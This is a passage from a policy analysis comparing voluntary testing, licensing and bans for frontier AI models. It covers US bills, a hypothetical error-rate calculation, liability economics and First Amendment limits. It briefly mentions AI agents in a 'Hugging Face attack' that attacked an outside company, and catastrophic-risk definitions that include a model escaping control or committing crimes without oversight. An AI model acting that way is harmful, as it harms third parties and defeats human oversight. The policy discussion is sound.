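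The FRONTIER Act would probably leave SB 813 alone, because a voluntary program imposes no obligations on developers. The bill is meant to replace rules like the Illinois audits, so federal preemption would affect Illinois most, the one state that had made outside assessment compulsory.

### What a buyer would learn

If the FRONTIER Act became law, the IVO reports would not help a hospital find out which of two chatbots invents fewer drug interactions, because the bill is concerned with catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that injured 1,000 patients by giving them the wrong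 dose would not meet this definition, because each injury would be a separate incident.

The report that developers publish with each new model would list the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, along with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The developer would not have to include an accuracy score, and the annual audit would check only the developer's safety policy. The hospital would therefore still depend on public benchmarks or its own tests.

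SB 813 is broader, since its IVOs could assess the risks of any AI system, including a hospital chatbot. But the annual reports they send to the state would describe their methods, funding and qualifications, not the results for particular products. The hospital would see a result only if the developer or the IVO chose to share it. Under Liccardo's bill, whether the chatbot's ordinary errors were assessed would depend on whether CAISI's risk categories included them.

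There are two reasons to write the bills this way. Buyers have more reason to check a model's accuracy than its danger to other people, and a law requiring every developer to publish accuracy scores would face First Amendment objections like those that Public Knowledge and its allies raised against the FTC. The FRONTIER Act would preempt only state rules about catastrophic risks, so a state could still require developers to publish their error rates on medical questions, for example.

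## Testing, licensing and prohibition compared

A policy on AI models can fail by letting a dangerous model reach the public, or by keeping a harmless one from people who would benefit from it. Published tests, licenses and bans lead to these two errors in very different proportions.

### One hundred hypothetical releases

Suppose developers release 100 models and 2 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average it flags 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

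If an official refuses a license to every flagged model, licensing stops 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones on average, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one dangerous release is worth more than about 6 wrongful refusals. A total ban stops both dangerous models and all 98 harmless ones, which raises that threshold to 49. Compared with licensing, the ban stops 0.4 more dangerous models and 88.2 more harmless ones, or about 220 harmless models for each additional dangerous one. Someone who thinks a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should therefore prefer licensing to a ban, and a ban to doing nothing.

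Publishing the same results reduces the use of flagged models only if buyers who know the results choose to use those models less. The table is based on an assumed drop in their use of 75% when the buyers themselves would suffer the harm and 5% when strangers would. Two models that each lose half their use count as one release stopped.

| Policy | Dangerous releases stopped | Harmless releases stopped | Harmless releases stopped per dangerous one |
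|---|---|---|---|
| Published results, buyers bear the harm | 1.2 | 7.4 | 6 |
| Published results, strangers bear the harm | 0.08 | 0.5 | 6 |
| License | 1.6 | 9.8 | 6 |
| Total ban | 2 | 98 | 49 |

Publication and licensing have the same ratio because buyers and officials act on the same flags. Buyers who know their own needs can improve on that ratio. For example, a law firm can ignore a warning about drug doses that a hospital would take seriously. But the 0.08 is probably too high, since a criminal who wants help with a weapon won't be among the customers who leave.

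The result depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If only 2 releases in 1,000 were dangerous, the license would stop 62 harmless models for each dangerous one it stopped. Requiring a model to fail two independent tests of this quality before officials refused it could reduce these errors. With 2 dangerous models in 100 releases, this rule would stop an average of 1.28 dangerous models and 0.98 harmless ones. In practice, the two tests may make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

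The calculation also leaves out differences in how permanent mistakes are and how easy each policy is to enforce. The next table compares the policies on the questions the calculation does not cover.

| Question | Published voluntary tests | License before release | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely error | Dangerous models stay on sale | Officials refuse harmless models and approve some dangerous ones | Harmless models never appear |
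| Who bears the harm | Users, and strangers who had no say | Developers and customers of refused models; victims of approved ones | Everyone who would have benefited |
| Speed | Nobody has to wait for a result | Every covered release waits | Takes effect at once, and may last for years |
| Cost of entry | Low | High for startups that must pay for the evidence | No legal entry |
| Political capture | Developers can influence assessors through access and fees | Large companies can shape the standards, and officials can punish critics | Officials can stretch or narrow the definition |
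| False reassurance | A high score on the wrong test | A government seal on a model that later fails | A belief that the danger has gone when others are still building |
| Openly released models | Anyone can test them, but nobody can recall them | Can stop a first release at home but not abroad | Hard to enforce against private copies |
| Reversing a mistake | An assessor can correct a score quickly | An appeal can free a refused model, but nothing recalls a downloaded one | A permanent ban needs a new law |

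### The burden of proof

Much of the dispute is about what to do while nobody knows how many future models will be dangerous. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that freedom to innovate should be the default. He wanted Congress to regulate what AI systems do rather than how developers build them, and to use existing agencies before creating a new one. The federal government has 436 departments by his count, and many were already looking at AI in their own fields. Thierer objected to treating new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", which is roughly how licensing treats them.

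Relying on existing regulators is a good default for inaccurate answers. A medical device regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would, and it can act on errors that people have observed. This approach works less well for a catastrophe, because the regulator would act only after people had died.

Thierer's position, as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes it, is that experimentation should go ahead unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". Two years after the testimony, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That threat looks concrete and near-term, so someone could accept Thierer's rule and still support requiring approval for models with strong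 hacking skills, though not for large models in general.

### Waiting times and compliance costs

Developers often release new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, uses this contrast to argue against requiring approval before release. The comparison is extreme, because the audit-based license Beier and MacCarthy proposed would set a deadline modeled on merger reviews, which usually last 30 days.

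Writing the standards could take longer than applying them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual steps for a major federal rule. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, plus the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, so by the time a rule took effect, a downloadable model could match the frontier model that prompted it. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, and rules on military matters or emergencies can skip the comment period.

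A private assessor can replace an outdated benchmark without going through any of this. But it can't make a developer wait for the result before releasing a model, so buyers may use the model for months before they learn what is wrong with it.

The cost of approval also falls more heavily on small companies. Suppose the evidence for one application costs $10 million. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in that much in about two and a half hours, but a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend half its annual revenue. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes this objection to government approval. Exempting small developers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls mandatory audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. The harm to startups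 depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

AEI also argues that because developers can't stop their own models from inventing answers, a government program could hardly certify a model as safe, and its certificate would give a false sense of security. This would be a strong objection to a license that promised accuracy, but a license for biological risk has a narrower purpose. Officials could reasonably conclude that a model gives no useful help with a pathogen even if they expect it to misquote court cases.

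### Models that anyone can download

Unlicensed AI would be harder to police than pirate radio, to which former FCC chairman Wheeler compared it in a February 2024 Brookings article. The FCC finds pirate stations using vehicles with direction-finding equipment, and it once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Direction finding works because pirate stations have to broadcast, but someone can run a downloaded model without sending out any signal.

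Wheeler also thought that licenses suit scarce things. Two stations can't share a frequency, so someone has to choose between them, but any number of people can run a copy of the same model. Requiring licenses only "above a certain scale" would therefore protect the biggest companies from competitors and leave smaller models that can be used for fraud unlicensed. The effects-based standards that Wheeler preferred would suit fraud and discrimination, which a regulator can punish afterward and stop from recurring, but they would offer less protection against a danger that only the largest models pose.

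Castro adds that foreign developers will keep publishing capable models, so an American license would burden American companies without denying the technology to determined criminals. If that is right, the eight-month gap suggests that if the United States refused to approve its most dangerous model, a foreign equivalent might be available for download within a year. The refusal could still be worthwhile as a protection against cyberattacks, because eight months is enough time to repair a lot of software. It would help much less with biological weapons unless governments could use the time to build defenses.

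None of the policies can undo the publication of a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that developers can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so a law that requires developers to report incidents will miss most incidents involving downloadable models. Outside testers have an advantage with these models because they can examine them without anyone's permission.

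### Depp's case for testing without permission

In *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay, Jeffrey Depp draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to make a broader case for testing without licensing. Depp writes for the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group.

1. Knowledge about safety is scattered among developers, customers and victims, and much of it doesn't exist until people use a system.
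2. Established companies tend to capture regulation and use it against competitors.
3. No finite set of tests can prove that a changing system will behave well with every user and tool.

Depp concludes that developers should keep testing, and that government should not turn the results into a "permission slip".

The first step is convincing for everyday errors. A laboratory can't foresee how every hospital will connect a model to its own records, and the hospital's staff will notice problems that no benchmark includes. But knowledge about catastrophic risks is much more concentrated. A few developers know what their unreleased models can do, and governments hold the classified information needed to judge whether a model's advice about a weapon would work. A million ordinary users won't discover whether a model can help make a pathogen, and it would be dangerous for them to try.

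Learning from failures also involves harm, and not always to the people who learn. Depp says the Hugging Face attack taught the industry a great deal because OpenAI's test failed in an unexpected way. But the agents attacked another company, which had not agreed to take part.

For the second step, Depp cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Wheeler's experience at the FCC supports this. But capture can also happen without licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that whoever defines the measure of AI self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI's framework would have CAISI develop that measure with the companies CAISI evaluates. A company that influences a benchmark can influence everyone who relies on it, including insurers and private auditors.

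Officials can also use a license to punish or control companies. Castro suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department would have gone differently if the government could easily have delayed the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, cites China's algorithm registry, which began as a light requirement that applied after deployment. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. The Center for American Progress imagines an American administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

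That last example comes from the current arrangement, which has no licensing law. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) opposes a formal approval process but thinks the informal one may be worse. Under a law, officials would have to give public reasons and companies could appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private to get its models back. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the government had still not published its framework in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. So the fear of political abuse is a good reason to limit officials' power, but rejecting a licensing law doesn't limit that power when officials can use export controls.

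The third step is true. Even thousands of clean trials only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and only for similar uses. But a license doesn't have to certify perfect safety. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs that harm some patients because officials judge that the benefits outweigh the harm. Depp accepts that approval "manages uncertainty" and doesn't remove it. Although the test in the hypothetical misses a fifth of dangerous models, the license is still worth having if a dangerous release would do enough harm.

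### If tests can't certify safety, can markets use them?

A licensing official, a hospital choosing a chatbot and an insurer setting a premium all rely on the same imperfect tests. If nobody can establish that a model is safe, the insurer can't know what to charge.

Depp replies that a market doesn't need a final answer. Developers would write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. They would repeat tests after important changes, release new versions in stages and keep records. Customers and auditors could challenge the argument, and insurers could require safeguards before offering cover. Courts would make companies pay for harm according to how much control they had and whether they were at fault.

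An insurer can raise a premium after a bad month, and two hospitals can come to different decisions about the same model. This is an advantage over a license that officials grant once and never revisit, but licensing doesn't have to be a one-time decision. Depp borrows the idea of continuous checking from drug manufacturing, where companies keep measuring quality after production begins. By Depp's own account, the FDA is flexible about methods, but the duty to control quality is legally enforceable. Developers may not be as careful without that duty.

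Some evidence suggests that liability can make products safer. Depp cites a 2026 study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that companies facing product-liability lawsuits introduced fewer new devices while the cases were going on, but that the lawsuits also led companies to develop safer ones. Depp opposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if it had not been careless, because it could make developers responsible for misuse they couldn't foresee.

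Liability works best when the company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. If a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to $200 million on prevention, one-fiftieth of what prevention would be worth to everyone. The amount would be smaller still under Depp's fault-based rule, because some victims would fail to prove carelessness. Insurance has a similar limit, since few insurers would cover $1 trillion.

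Voluntary testing also lets developers limit what outsiders examine or refuse testing altogether. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. In the hypothetical, if the developers of half the dangerous models declined the test, it would catch 0.8 dangerous models instead of 1.6. Buyers could treat a refusal as a warning, but salad dressing shoppers didn't respond to nondisclosure that way, and buyers who face none of the harm have little reason to. Mandatory disclosure doesn't fully solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's framework, a developer would write its own safety policy and report, then decide what to leave out. The annual auditor would check whether the developer complied with the policy, but not whether the report was complete.

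A release license doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Encode AI, says that many of the most worrying risks come from that use. Extra barriers to release wouldn't reduce those risks, and they would lengthen the time when only the company has access. Assessors with a legal right to inspect internal models could examine something like the Hugging Face prototype, even without any say over releases.

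Depp's case is therefore weak for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but strong for a chatbot that gives a customer wrong answers. The customer notices at least some of the mistakes, the developer can afford the damages, and both can learn from what happened.

### When an assessor becomes a licensor

Depp accepts outside testing but warns that it becomes licensing once the law forbids a developer to release a model without the reviewer's approval. The warning applies to private assessors as well as government agencies, even if the law doesn't call the approval a license.

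Under OpenAI's framework, a developer could release a model after an unfavorable evaluation report or with no report at all. The Institute for Security and Technology says the evaluator would work like a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. It is also concerned that disclosure doesn't prevent a release the evaluator warned against, and that liability afterward doesn't undo a catastrophe. It suggests a limited extension so that a missed deadline doesn't automatically permit release.

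Beier and MacCarthy's plan is a form of licensing despite its automatic approvals, because a bad finding has legal force. The FRONTIER Act is closer to OpenAI's framework for ordinary releases, although the Commerce Department could change that with rules requiring developers to act on an IVO's findings.

State legislatures have hesitated to require outside assessments of AI models, even ones that couldn't block a release. CSIS reports that California's lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to their frontier AI bill in July 2025 and then took it out. New York's lawmakers removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition, and only Illinois had enacted one by June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends. Fear that assessment will turn into licensing may be part of the reason, although developers also had simpler reasons to object, such as cost.

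Customers can have a similar effect. If every hospital insists on a favorable report from the same auditor, a developer without one can't sell to hospitals. But the developer can still try another auditor or persuade one hospital to buy without the report, which it couldn't do if the requirement were law. For that reason, an assessor with legal power over releases should have to follow public standards and face appeals, as a government agency would.

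Someone needs the power to block a release if the aim is to keep a catastrophic model from being released at all, so giving testers that power isn't a decisive objection to third-party testing. But Congress should grant it openly, because a company that learns too late that its auditor was a licensor has had no chance to argue for protections against that power.

### Approval and the First Amendment

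Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it. Castro compares AI models to publications. American law punishes fraud and defamation after they happen, and doesn't make authors submit their books for approval. Even the narrow exception for former national security officials has led to years of disputes over delays.

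In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs for two reasons. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and limit what a model will say. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a recent Supreme Court decision about editorial control.

Even if a model's answers are speech, its weights may not be. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights because they enable dangerous acts, regardless of what they express. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions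 of this kind on source code. Michel Paradis argued in Lawfare, by contrast, that language models are themselves a form of pure speech because they model expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software or AI output is speech. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights but probably does protect training algorithms, and they advise lawmakers to prepare for strong protection anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, likewise wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections even though the status of weights is unclear.

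A licensing requirement could survive strict scrutiny in some cases. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. A similar argument could support limits on models that help make biological weapons, but some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

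Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing law needs if it restricts speech:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify each refusal

Most of the proposals would have trouble meeting this list of safeguards. None of the four Senate plans has a public deadline. Many supporters of licensing want a law that makes developers prove their models safe, which would conflict with the last safeguard. The informal system of 2026 would have done even worse. A court might not require the safeguards if it decided that the law regulated how developers distribute models, regardless of what the models express. But it would be risky for Congress to count on such a ruling, because tests for weapons advice depend on the content of a model's answers.

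A ban is harder to defend. Mark and Scher say that if models are speech, an outright prohibition comes close to a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal district court applied that standard and stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing what was supposedly the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The case became moot after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court settled the question. The government had clear evidence of what a hydrogen bomb can do, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems for traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is a much weaker claim about harm.

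Besides free speech, another legal limit is the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license AI models in general. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download.

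Mandatory testing can also raise First Amendment problems if the law forces developers to publish the results. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state disclosure requirements may be unconstitutional, and they call California an early test case. Courts used to be fairly lenient when a law required businesses to state facts, but that changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices at crisis pregnancy centers, according to the Lawfare version of their article. An assessor that buys an ordinary subscription, runs its own tests and publishes the scores avoids the problem, because the government isn't forcing anyone to speak.
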